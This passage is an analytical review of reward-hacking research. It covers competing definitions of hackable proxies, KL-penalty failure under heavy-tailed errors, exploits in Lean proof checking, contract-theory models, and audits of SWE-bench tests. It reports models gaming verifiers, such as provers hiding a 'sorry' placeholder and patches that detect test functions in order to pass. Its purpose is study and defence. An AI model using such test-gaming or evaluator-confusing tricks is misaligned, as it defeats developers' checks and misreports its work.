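In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that Skalse and colleagues' definition is too strict because almost no realistic proxy could meet it. They also want a definition that separates reasonable proxies from absurd ones. For example, rewarding the exact opposite of the true objective leads to terrible behaviour, but nobody would call that score a hacked proxy.

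Their definition starts from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A score counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A proxy is hackable if this is true of at least one of the policies that score highest on it.

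The two definitions can disagree. The following policies mix the three behaviours from the previous table:

| Policy | Maintainable fix | Messy fix | No fix | Test score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Careful | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hasty | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The hasty policy has a higher test score than the careful one but a lower true value, so the proxy is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, though harmless under Laidlaw and colleagues'. The test score and the true value have a correlation of 0.95 under the base policy. Every policy with a perfect score writes some mixture of the two fixes, so its true value is at least 0.60, compared with 0.32 for the base policy.

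This verdict depends on the base policy. If the base policy already had a true value of 0.70, the hasty policy would be worse than it, and the same test suite would be hackable on both definitions. The verdict also depends on the worst result that earns a perfect score. If the suite accepted a worthless special case for every bug, a policy could score 1.00 with a true value of zero. But if the special case passed on only 10 of 100 bugs, the worst policy with a perfect score would use it for those ten and write messy fixes for the rest. Its true value would be 0.54, still above the base policy's. So on this definition, a verifier can make many mistakes without being hackable.

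Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the base policy:

true gain ÷ σ<sub>true</sub> ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain ÷ σ<sub>proxy</sub> − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

Here *r* is the correlation, each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. For the hasty policy, χ² is 4 and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.26, close to the actual gain of 0.28. If the base policy writes a worthless special case once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always writes it has a χ² of 999, and the bound no longer guarantees any true gain.

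The bound suggests penalising policies for moving away from the base policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five settings. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked a motorway's on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway could flow freely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. With the best penalty, it rose to −1,150, close to the −930 that came from training on the true reward. In all five settings, training without a penalty produced a lower true reward than the base policy. But the experiments show that a developer can prevent the damage without correcting the proxy.

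### Repairing a proxy with feedback

A developer can also correct the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) add a learned correction to a human-written reward function in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. In each round, their method trains a policy on the current reward and collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. It then adjusts the correction to fit the preferences, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high.

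Once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, its true value is provably at least as high as the reference policy's. This is because the corrected proxy reward must agree with every comparison so far. If the trained policy did worse than the reference policy, the comparisons would reveal this and the next correction would change the policy. With the reference policy as the base, the corrected proxy is no longer hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the proof shows only that it is unhackable relative to a set of two policies, the trained one and the reference.

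The proof makes the strong assumptions that the preferences contain no errors, that they cover every pair of behaviours the two policies can produce, and that training finds the best policy for each corrected reward. The experiments used simulated preferences with some noise, but the method still beat the reference policy in all four test environments, including the traffic simulation. In a simulation of insulin treatment, however, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

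Repairing the score with enough feedback can therefore keep a policy from doing worse than a chosen baseline, but the repaired score may still rank many other policies wrongly.

### Errors too extreme for a penalty to contain

Many developers penalise a policy for drifting from the starting model, usually by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of its outputs have changed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely. Their argument has four premises:

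1. The proxy score is the true value plus an error.
2. The only safeguard is a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model.
3. Under the starting model, the error is *heavy-tailed*, which means that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential rate.
4. The true value is not heavy-tailed.

It follows that some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no drift, yet are no better than the starting model.

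Suppose that the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*³. A policy that raises the chance of an error above 1,000 to 1 percent adds at least 10 to its average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the chance of an error above one million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but with a divergence of only about 0.0003. Choosing rarer and more extreme errors can make the divergence, and therefore the penalty, arbitrarily small. If the chance of a large error fell exponentially, as *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, any policy that gained 10 would have a divergence of at least 7.6.

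The third premise is false for a pass/fail check, because a score that is always 0 or 1 has no extreme values. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. The argument could apply to tasks with scores that have no upper limit, such as METR's task of writing a fast program. If the score were the ratio of the old running time to the new one, a program that made its running time appear close to zero could get an enormous score.

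Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are models trained to predict human preferences. The rewards appeared light-tailed, although one set of random inputs gave ambiguous results. Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of the true value. In that case, if the true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes it grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't independent of the true value. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but large errors occur only among mediocre answers. Selecting for very high scores then picks mediocre answers with large positive errors.

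### Rewards that the agent cannot trust

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent may be unable to tell which of its rewards are wrong. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot also receives reward for baking cakes. It cannot tell from the rewards alone which of the two is genuine and which is false.

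The proof assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent sees only the observed rewards, and that any relation between true and observed rewards is possible. Every possible world then has a mirror world in which each true reward *x* becomes 1 − *x* and the errors change so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. If it collects 80 points of true reward over 100 steps in one world, it collects 20 in the other, so no way of learning can do well in both. Everitt and colleagues conclude that every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

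They acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because the assumptions allow observed rewards to be unrelated to true ones. Their next theorem is stronger. Suppose there are ten states whose rewards might be wrong, at most two are actually wrong, high rewards are common, and the agent can move freely. The worst-case loss still approaches 0.9 per step, where 1 is the most an agent could earn. This holds for an agent that maximises observed reward and, for almost any prior beliefs, for one that treats rewards only as evidence about what is truly valuable.

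The second result assumes that the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the agent can also learn about the shower from elsewhere, such as from a person's evaluation, other evidence can contradict the false reward. This alone does not overcome the first result, because without a limit on the errors, every source could be wrong in a consistent way. Everitt and colleagues prove that, with such a limit, an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a place known to be reliable or from enough other places. If at most *q* places give false reports, observations from more than 2*q* places are enough, because the majority must be right.

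Coding tasks offer a rough parallel. An attempt that edits its own tests corrupts the report on itself. *CUA-SWE* runs the original tests on a clean copy, which restores a report that the attempt cannot alter. Rerunning the original tests would not expose code that special-cases them, because the code would wrongly pass again. The majority argument requires most of the reports to be correct. Corrupted rewards therefore show that errors in a score cannot be detected from the score alone, but they leave open whether a developer can find those errors by other means.

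### Chess

In chess, a program can receive 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. If the designers want only the best tournament results, this outcome check is the true objective. A policy that scores higher is better by definition, so no policy can hack the check. Skalse and colleagues' theorem allows for this, because identical reward functions rank all policies identically.

A small change to the scoring is enough to make it hackable. Suppose the training score counts draws as losses. A policy that wins half its games and loses the rest scores 0.5 in both training and the tournament. One that wins 40 percent and draws the rest scores 0.4 in training and 0.7 in the tournament. Training on this score would favour the first policy, even though it does worse in the tournament.

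The result of a chess game is an exact check on a program only if the designers just want it to win legal games and the program can't tamper with the board. If they also want it to play instructive games against beginners, the result leaves out part of their objective. If the program can edit the file that records the position, the recorded result may not be the result of a legal game.

### Proofs checked by computer

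Formal proof checking is a more useful test, because developers now train language models with it. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the user states a theorem in a formal language and writes a proof, often as a series of commands called tactics. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that Lean translates the tactics into a complete proof term, which a trusted component called the kernel checks. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes an example of outcome-based training with Lean, in which the model writes 32 candidate proofs for each theorem and each proof gets its reward only after Lean has checked all of it.

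If the true objective is a valid proof of the formal statement, the kernel's check is almost exact. Unlike a test suite, it doesn't rely on a sample of cases. The weak points are the formal statement and the software around the kernel.

Provers have exploited proof-checking software. In Lean, a user can leave part of a proof unfinished by writing "sorry", which normally triggers a warning. Before version 4.20, a bug in the "apply?" tactic could suppress that warning, so that an unfinished proof appeared complete. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, trace at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug, including two for problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from a university competition.

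A later audit found more. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, checked which axioms each accepted proof relied on. On PutnamBench, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced proofs that compiled and passed the usual scan for "sorry", but still depended on the placeholder axiom behind it:

| Attempts per problem | False proofs from plain sampling | False proofs from tree search |
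|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Vamshi and Yang don't conclude from their counts that tree search finds more exploits, though one might expect it to, since it uses Lean's verdicts to decide which approaches to pursue. Ammanamanchi and colleagues go further and predict that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The evidence covers only one family of models and one bug. It also comes from finished models, so it doesn't establish how often the bug earned reward in training.

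Developers can close this route. Lean's maintainers have fixed the bug, and listing the axioms behind a proof exposes a hidden placeholder. The Lean community has also released a stricter checker, comparator, which accepts only a conservative set of axioms and bans some risky tactics. These repairs take little work compared with writing better tests for ordinary software, because a formal proof already has an exact standard of correctness.

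Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Subtraction often causes mistakes because 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a formula can change meaning without causing an error. In an early version of one benchmark problem, the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could pass with a trivial proof unrelated to the intended problem.

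Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults, and Lean could certify 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Many of the versions share problems, so these figures don't give an error rate. The faults can raise a prover's score by making problems easier or lower it by making them impossible.

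Whether a proof verifier can be hacked depends on the objective. A proof from contradictory assumptions is a valid success if the objective is to prove the formal statement, but a false positive if the objective is to solve the original problem.

### How much the word "imperfect" assumes

The claim that every outcome check can be hacked is false. Some checks, such as those used in chess and proof checking, measure exactly what their designers want, at least when the designers want something narrow. A defender of the claim could reply that such a check is not a proxy, because a proxy is by nature imperfect. But if "imperfect" means "ranks some pair of policies wrongly", the claim is only the tautology that every hackable check is hackable.

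The version worth defending lies between these two. On this version, a check is imperfect if it misjudges some result the model can produce, and any imperfect check ranks some pair of policies wrongly. That conclusion does not always follow, as the three fixed behaviours above showed. It does follow for pass/fail checks that are not constant, provided the model can mix its behaviours. For richer scores, Skalse and colleagues' theorem gives a similar result under its stronger condition on the set of policies.

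Whether a particular check is imperfect is a separate question. Wang and Huang's premise that evaluations always miss some aspect of quality is plausible for writing maintainable software, but much less so for winning a chess game that is protected from tampering.

### From hackable to hacked

Even a check with known mistakes may do more good than harm in training. In the booking example, two of sixteen attempts were real fixes, two were hacks and twelve failed. If training optimally balances test score against a KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues' analysis implies that it multiplies the probability of each result by a factor that depends only on the score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Every pass gets the same factor, whether or not it is honest. If that factor is nine times as large for passes as for failures, real fixes and hacks each triple, from 12.5 to 37.5 percent of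 attempts.

A policy that always writes the real fix and one that always writes the special case both score 1, so without a penalty, the same training could end with either policy or almost any mix of the two. The proxy is equally hackable either way, but only the real fix gives the hotel working software. The result depends on which behaviours the model tries early and often, and on whether chance shifts training toward one of them before the other disappears.

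Skalse and colleagues deliberately make no assumptions about the path that training takes. They write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and that many of the wrongly ranked pairs of policies their definition counts are irrelevant in practice. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes might have a policy available that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty. That policy would make the proxy hackable, but nobody needs to worry that training will miss it. They suggest that future work should weight each wrongly ranked pair by the chance that training would encounter it. Those chances depend on the model's starting behaviour, the tasks and the training method, none of which appears in the theorems.

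## The argument from incomplete measurement

Skalse and colleagues' theorem leaves open which way training will move a policy. An older argument from economics predicts the direction: workers whose pay depends on one part of a job put more effort into that part and neglect the rest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models a principal who wants work done and an agent who divides attention among several tasks. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests. The model supports the opponents if teaching basic skills takes time away from teaching the rest and nobody can measure how well the rest is taught. If teaching basic skills makes the rest easier to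 teach, the case for paying by test scores becomes stronger.

When tasks compete, the remedy is a weaker incentive. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works, and that a careless job is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the owner should then pay a fixed wage, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the builder's attention to speed. They assume that people willingly do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the owner asks.

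Outcome-based training has no exact equivalent of a fixed wage, because a model learns nothing from a constant score. The nearest equivalent is a milder incentive, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### Wang and Huang's model

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had already compared reward functions with contracts that leave things out, either because nobody can write a complete contract or because writing one costs too much. Wang and Huang turn the comparison into a theorem. They start from five axioms:

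1. The quality of a piece of work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality.
3. The model's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The model has a limited amount of effort to divide among the qualities.
5. When a model can combine tools, each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools in some fixed share of all pairs.

The main result needs only the first four. Effort on a quality always improves it, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. The designers give each quality a true weight *w*, and the evaluation gives each quality it measures a reward weight *r*. The model then behaves as if it were maximising the sum of the qualities under these *effective weights*:

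measured quality: λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)*w*

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. It describes how far behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designers' own aims.

The ratio of effective weight to true weight is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and larger for every measured one. If one unmeasured quality received at least its ideal amount of effort, every other unmeasured quality would too, and every measured quality would receive more than its ideal amount because its relative weight is larger. The total would then exceed the effort available. Therefore, provided that the ideal and actual divisions of effort both give every quality some, every unmeasured quality gets too little, and the total value falls short of the best possible.

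Suppose the hotel values correct bills and maintainable code equally, with a true weight of 1 each, but its tests measure only the bills, with a reward weight of 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort is 1. The ideal is an even split, worth √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.414. If λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for the bills and 0.5 for the code. With square roots, effort divides in proportion to the squares of the weights, so 0.8 goes to the bills and 0.2 to the code.

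| λ | Effort on bills | Effort on code | Total value | Loss from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.412 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.342 | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.095 | 22.6% |

The example also shows that the tests are hackable, because moving from the even split to the 0.8–0.2 split raises measured quality from 0.707 to 0.894 while total value falls. Wang and Huang's theorem therefore supports the in-principle claim for any evaluation that leaves out something the designers value. They take it as an axiom that every evaluation does so.

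### The size of the shortfall

The theorem guarantees a shortfall but does not determine its size. In the hotel example, the loss for small λ is roughly λ²/8, so at λ = 0.01 it is about 0.001 percent, too small for anyone to notice.

The shortfall is also relative to an ideal, not to the model's performance before training. If λ is 0.5 and training makes a ninth more effort available, the model produces as much value as an ideal model with the original amount of effort. So training on an incomplete score could leave the hotel better off even though the theorem holds.

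An earlier model does address size. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a robot that optimises only some of the attributes its owner values, in a world of limited resources. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the robot's objective ends at its minimum. In one example, a recommendation system's designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If all four start at 5, their total is 20. If the system then maximises only revenue and engagement quality, and none of the four can fall below zero, the total drops to about 14.1.

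That is a loss of 29 percent, the same as the hotel would lose at a λ of 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot is connected to its owner's aims only through the proxy, so it corresponds to a λ of 1. Their theorem about unlimited losses also requires that the neglected attributes can fall far enough. If maintainability can only fall to zero, the damage is limited, but the harm from a program that can delete a hotel's records might far outweigh the value of its useful work.

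### Whether training can remove the pull of the score

The theorem assumes that λ is above zero. Wang and Huang defend this with their third axiom, that behaviour responds to evaluation. They argue that if it did not, no alignment training could work, so anyone who rejects the axiom must also deny that alignment is possible.

But the axiom concerns whether training has an effect, while λ describes the resulting behaviour. A model could respond strongly to training and still finish with the right priorities, for instance because it also learned from examples of maintainable code. Its λ would then be close to zero, which the axioms allow because they set no minimum for λ.

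Measuring λ is difficult too. Wang and Huang propose comparing how a model behaves when it is being evaluated with how it behaves when it is not. A model that had picked up a lasting habit of writing unreadable code would behave the same way in both conditions, so the comparison could give a low λ for a model that training had badly distorted.

Wang and Huang accept that training can lower λ, and mention developers who correct an agent's failures and later train the model on the corrections. They reply that the shortfall remains as long as λ is above zero, and that new tools keep adding unmeasured qualities. This reply preserves the theorem, but a shortfall that training can make negligible gives little support to the claim that hacking will persist in practice.

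They also recommend both lowering λ and improving the evaluation's coverage, arguing that each makes the other more valuable. But in the hotel example, better coverage is worth less when λ is lower. Measuring maintainability as well as correctness recovers 5.1 percent of the value if λ is 0.5, but only 0.1 percent if λ is 0.1. Their formula also implies that the two improvements are partial substitutes, since the loss from missing coverage grows with λ. This matters for the dispute between the recipe and verifier-cost claims, because if a change of recipe lowers λ cheaply, developers can leave more qualities unmeasured without losing much value.

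### Neglect and cheating

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave students answers to questions on statewide tests to improve her performance rating. This differs from spending more time on arithmetic and less on essays, which does make students better at arithmetic.

In Wang and Huang's propositions, an agent can only behave like the second teacher, because the score rises only when a quality that the designers value improves. The model therefore contains no false positives. The special case for the guest's dates doesn't fit the model, even if "passes these particular tests" is treated as a quality, because the model requires every quality to have a positive true weight and the hotel doesn't value passing tests for its own sake. Wang and Huang's example of models that write long answers to please an evaluator has the same problem, since designers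 who want concise answers give length a negative value.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework is broader because it lets the agent spend effort on activities that affect the measure without helping the principal, such as manipulating accounts. A version of Wang and Huang's theorem that allowed such activities might cover special cases and altered tests, but their paper does not prove one.

A moderate shift of effort towards measured qualities is therefore not always reward hacking. The hotel might accept code that is a little harder to read in exchange for more accurate bills. The shift becomes hacking when the designers would reject the result, and the theorem does not establish when that happens.

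Experiments with rubrics show that this neglect can leave a model worse than it was before training. A rubric is a checklist of criteria that a judge model applies to each answer, and the verdicts become the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its starting version when judges used the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the starting version when they compared the answers without it. More reliable judging of the criteria reduced this preference but did not remove it, because the rubric left out important ways an answer can be bad. This result is stronger than the theorem's prediction, which is only that the model will do worse than an ideal.

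Training can neglect a quality even when the reward measures it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubrics into dimensions and found that scores on some dimensions fell systematically while the total rose. Training favoured the dimensions that the rubric covered most heavily. Wang and Huang's model similarly implies that, when qualities are equally productive, a measured quality can lose effort if its reward weight is too low.

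### One score for many qualities

One objection to the second axiom is that a judge could consider the whole result and give it an overall score, which would leave nothing out. Wang and Huang reply that, however much the judge considers, the score has only one dimension and cannot preserve all the information about many qualities. They argue that a model receiving only this score can improve in just one direction, with all other directions uncontrolled.

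The lost information does no harm if that one direction is the right one. Suppose the hotel's judge adds the correctness of the bills to the maintainability of the code, giving one number for two qualities, as the second axiom requires. A model that maximises this number splits its effort evenly and loses nothing, even at a λ of 1. Wahi's observation that a single score can rank outcomes correctly therefore applies in Wang and Huang's model, where the designers' objective is also a single number, the weighted sum of the qualities.

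The theorem avoids this case only because it assumes that the effective weights give unmeasured qualities no reward. That assumption fits an evaluation that omits qualities, but not one that combines several into a single score. Wang and Huang describe such a score when they explain sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. In their account, a reward model puts too much weight on user satisfaction relative to factual accuracy, so its score responds to both.

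Wang and Huang's *distortion index*, the effective weight divided by the true weight, relies on the same idea. They propose estimating the reward weights from a reward model to predict which qualities will suffer before anyone releases the trained model. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, turned the index into software that estimates how well a set of probes covers each quality. Nadaf's experiments were on reward models, not policies trained on them, so they don't test the prediction.

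In economics, too, one number can guide several activities. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an independent contractor who owns a business asset receives both the payment for current output and any change in the asset's value. If there is no measurement noise and the contractor keeps the full return, they divide their attention optimally between output and upkeep. The hard part is making the agent's return match the full value of the work.

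Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give exact conditions under which a single reward can represent a goal. A person's preferences must rank every pair of possibilities (completeness) without going in circles (transitivity). Adding the same chance of some third result to two options must not change which one the person prefers (independence), and small enough changes in probability must not make preferences jump (continuity). These four conditions are enough for a score that depends on the whole attempt, as in outcome-based training. A fifth condition, about how preferences change when events come later, is needed only if the reward at each step depends on that step alone.

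Some goals may fail these conditions. Bowling and colleagues mention that virtues such as justice and mercy may be incomparable, which would make the preferences incomplete. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the view that maximising a single cumulative reward is generally preferable to methods that keep several objectives apart. This dispute is about whether designers' aims always fit into one number. It does not help Wang and Huang's reply, because their model assumes that the aims do fit.

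A score with more dimensions does not solve the problem either, although Wang and Huang present it as the solution. Training usually has to combine the separate judgements again to determine which attempts to reinforce. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the failure of rubric rewards to this step. When points for one criterion can make up for points lost on another, a model can miss the main decision and recover the points with material that nobody requested. An overall judgement can also reflect more than one quality, since Xia and colleagues used an overall preference signal to find dimensions that a rubric had missed.

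A real judge may still combine the qualities wrongly. If the hotel's judge gave maintainability half its proper weight, a model that followed the score completely would again split its effort 0.8 to 0.2 and lose 5.1 percent. The number of scores judges produce doesn't determine whether they can weight the qualities accurately, so this step in Wang and Huang's argument adds no support to the in-principle claim.

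### More tools, more combinations

Wang and Huang's second proposition concerns agents that use tools, such as a calendar, a payment system and email. A developer must check whether the agent uses each tool correctly and whether the tools work properly together, for instance whether the dates from the calendar reach the payment system unchanged. With *T* tools there are *T*(*T* − 1)/2 pairs. If a share α of the pairs interact, the number of qualities to check is at least

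*T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang assume that evaluating each independent quality uses at least some fixed amount of the evaluation budget. If that budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers approaches zero.

Suppose half of all pairs interact and the developer can afford two checks per tool:

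| Tools | Interacting pairs | Qualities to check | Checks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 8 | Full |
| 20 | 95 | 115 | 40 | 35% |
| 100 | 2,475 | 2,575 | 200 | 8% |

Full coverage of 100 tools would take about 26 checks per tool instead of two. This supports the verifier-cost claim, because a developer with a large enough budget could still check everything.

The number of qualities, and therefore coverage, also depends on how an analyst divides up quality. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the number varies, but reply that their results hold for any division with more qualities than measurements. Every such division does leave some qualities unmeasured, but a finer one could turn 35 percent coverage into 10 percent without any change in the agent or the tests. Qualities also differ in importance, so two hundred well-chosen checks might cover most of what the hotel cares about.

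Lower coverage does not always mean a larger loss, either. Wang and Huang infer from their first proposition that distortion grows as coverage falls, but the proposition proves only that a shortfall exists. The square-root example is a counterexample when λ is 0.5, the true weights are equal, and every measured quality has a reward weight of 1. The loss is 5.7 percent of the best possible value with 20 tools but 2.9 percent with 100. With 100 tools, most qualities are unmeasured and receive equal effort, and the few measured ones draw little effort away from them.

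The result reverses if the evaluation concentrates its reward on fewer qualities. Suppose the total reward weight always equals the number of qualities and falls entirely on the measured ones. Each measured quality then has a reward weight of 2.9 with 20 tools and 12.9 with 100, and the loss rises from 17 to 50 percent. Wang and Huang's conclusion about worsening distortion therefore needs an assumption, missing from both the axioms and the proof, about how reward weights change as developers add tools.

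### Whether one end-to-end test is enough

The cost argument assumes that a developer must check each interaction separately. Software testers found a way to avoid some of this work decades ago. *The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) describes a telephone switch with four settings, each with three possible values. Testing every combination would take 81 tests, but nine well-chosen tests cover every pair of values. Each test covers many pairs at once, so the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings.

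*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives an exact formula for the fewest tests needed to cover every combination of values for every pair of on/off settings. If each test makes some tools available and withholds the others, five tests are enough to cover every pair of four tools. Twenty tools need eight tests, and 100 tools need ten. The 2,475 interacting pairs in the example above therefore do not each need a separate test.

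Checking a pair requires both exercising it and judging the result. An end-to-end test can judge the result without examining each pair, for example by checking whether the guest ended up with the right booking, bill and confirmation. If the calendar passed the wrong dates to the payment system, the bill would normally be wrong and the test would fail. A developer could then give the attempt a low score without knowing which interaction caused the failure.

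An end-to-end test can still miss faults. Two errors may cancel out, or the agent may make a perfect booking but delete another guest's. Giving the agent a tool does not ensure that the agent uses it, or that information passes between tools in every relevant order. Cohen and colleagues' tests are also meant to find accidental faults, whereas training favours any behaviour that passes. An agent might easily learn to special-case ten fixed tests, even if those tests reliably reveal accidental faults.

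The end-to-end test shows that quadratically many interactions need not require quadratically many tests, but it doesn't show how much work it takes to judge each result well enough. When the right outcome is clear, as with a bill, that work may grow slowly as tools are added. But if an outcome has many side effects or no agreed standard, judging it may become harder with every tool, and Wang and Huang's conclusion could still be right for a different reason.

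They suggest giving the same base model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation leaves out. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) is close to this test. It found that agents exploited evaluations more often in longer chains of tasks and on harder tasks, and that models with no exploits on standard tasks hacked some harder versions. However, these results concern chain length and difficulty rather than the number of tools, and exploits rather than neglected qualities. At least in that benchmark, simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7 percent, without lowering task success.

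### Conjectures about weakened evaluation

Both propositions treat the evaluation as fixed. Wang and Huang also ask what happens if a more capable agent makes itself harder to evaluate, and they label their answers as conjectures. They assume that the effective coverage of an evaluation may fall but never rises as the agent becomes more capable, because capable agents produce longer and more complicated work.

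They first conjecture that an agent spends all its effort on the work until it reaches some threshold of capability. Above that threshold, further work brings such small returns that the agent gains more by spending some effort on output that the evaluator can't assess accurately. They also conjecture that, just above this threshold, a more capable agent may produce less value for its designers, because the damage to the evaluation outweighs the extra work.

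They compare the return on honest work with the return on confusing the evaluator. Honest work has very high returns when effort is scarce and diminishing returns when it is plentiful, so at some point its return should fall below that of confusing the evaluator. The proof is incomplete because they have not shown in general that the net benefit of confusing the evaluator keeps rising with capability. Their assumption about coverage is also open to doubt, because they assume the evaluator stays fixed while the agent improves. Developers may use better models as judges, and a capable agent may explain its work more clearly.

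If Wang and Huang's conjectures are true, they support the verifier-cost claim, because as models improved, developers would have to pay more for the same coverage. But the conjectures concern output that is hard to assess and exclude changes to the evaluator's code, so neither they nor the propositions cover an agent that edits the hotel's tests.

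## Whether good checks cost too much

Wang and Huang's argument about cost rests on the number of tool combinations, which grows with the square of the number of tools. The verifier-cost claim can also rest on what happens when developers train and test coding agents. In that form it has three premises:

1. Every check that developers can afford accepts some bad solutions.
2. Training finds these solutions and reinforces them.
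3. As models get stronger and tasks get harder, the price of closing the gaps grows faster than developers' budgets.

The first two premises could be true even if good checks were inexpensive, so the claim that reward hacking is structural depends on the third. But the first two determine how good a check has to be.

### Bad solutions that pass

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, each with tests that a fix must pass. Its review was unusually careful. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three software engineers independently examined each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound.

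Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked 49 of these tasks. An AI model saw the bug report, the tests and the start of the correct fix, and tried to write a patch that would pass without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct fix on the same inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4 percent of tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, 57.8 percent did. One accepted patch checked which function had called it and changed its behavior only when the caller was one of two test functions.

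A patch can differ from the correct fix without being wrong, because a bug report can leave some behaviour open. On inputs that the bug report describes, accepted patches differed from the correct fix in 8.2 percent of tasks with the weaker attacker and 21.8 percent with the stronger one. The attacker was also given the correct fix, which a model in training would not get. When Rajan withheld it, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 57.8 to 32.0 percent. Nearly a third of its passing patches were the correct fix, so solving the problem can be the easiest way to pass when the bug is small.

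Repairing the tests does not remove every fault. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks, repaired or retired 480 of them. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version, and the tests for 23 still accepted a patch they should have rejected. The attacks succeeded on only 9 of 112 tasks in one recent coding benchmark and on none of 61 in a scientific computing benchmark. Formal proofs are an exception to the first premise, at least for the formal statement, because proof assistants such as Lean are what Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, call sound and deterministic verifiers. The first premise therefore fits ordinary software much better than mathematics, and even in software the fault rate varies widely.

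Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Most of the flawed tests required a particular implementation or checked for features missing from the problem description. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct repair fails unless it happens to use that name. OpenAI chose problems that models tend to fail, so the rate for the full set of 500 is probably lower. The 82 flawed problems make up 16 percent of that set.

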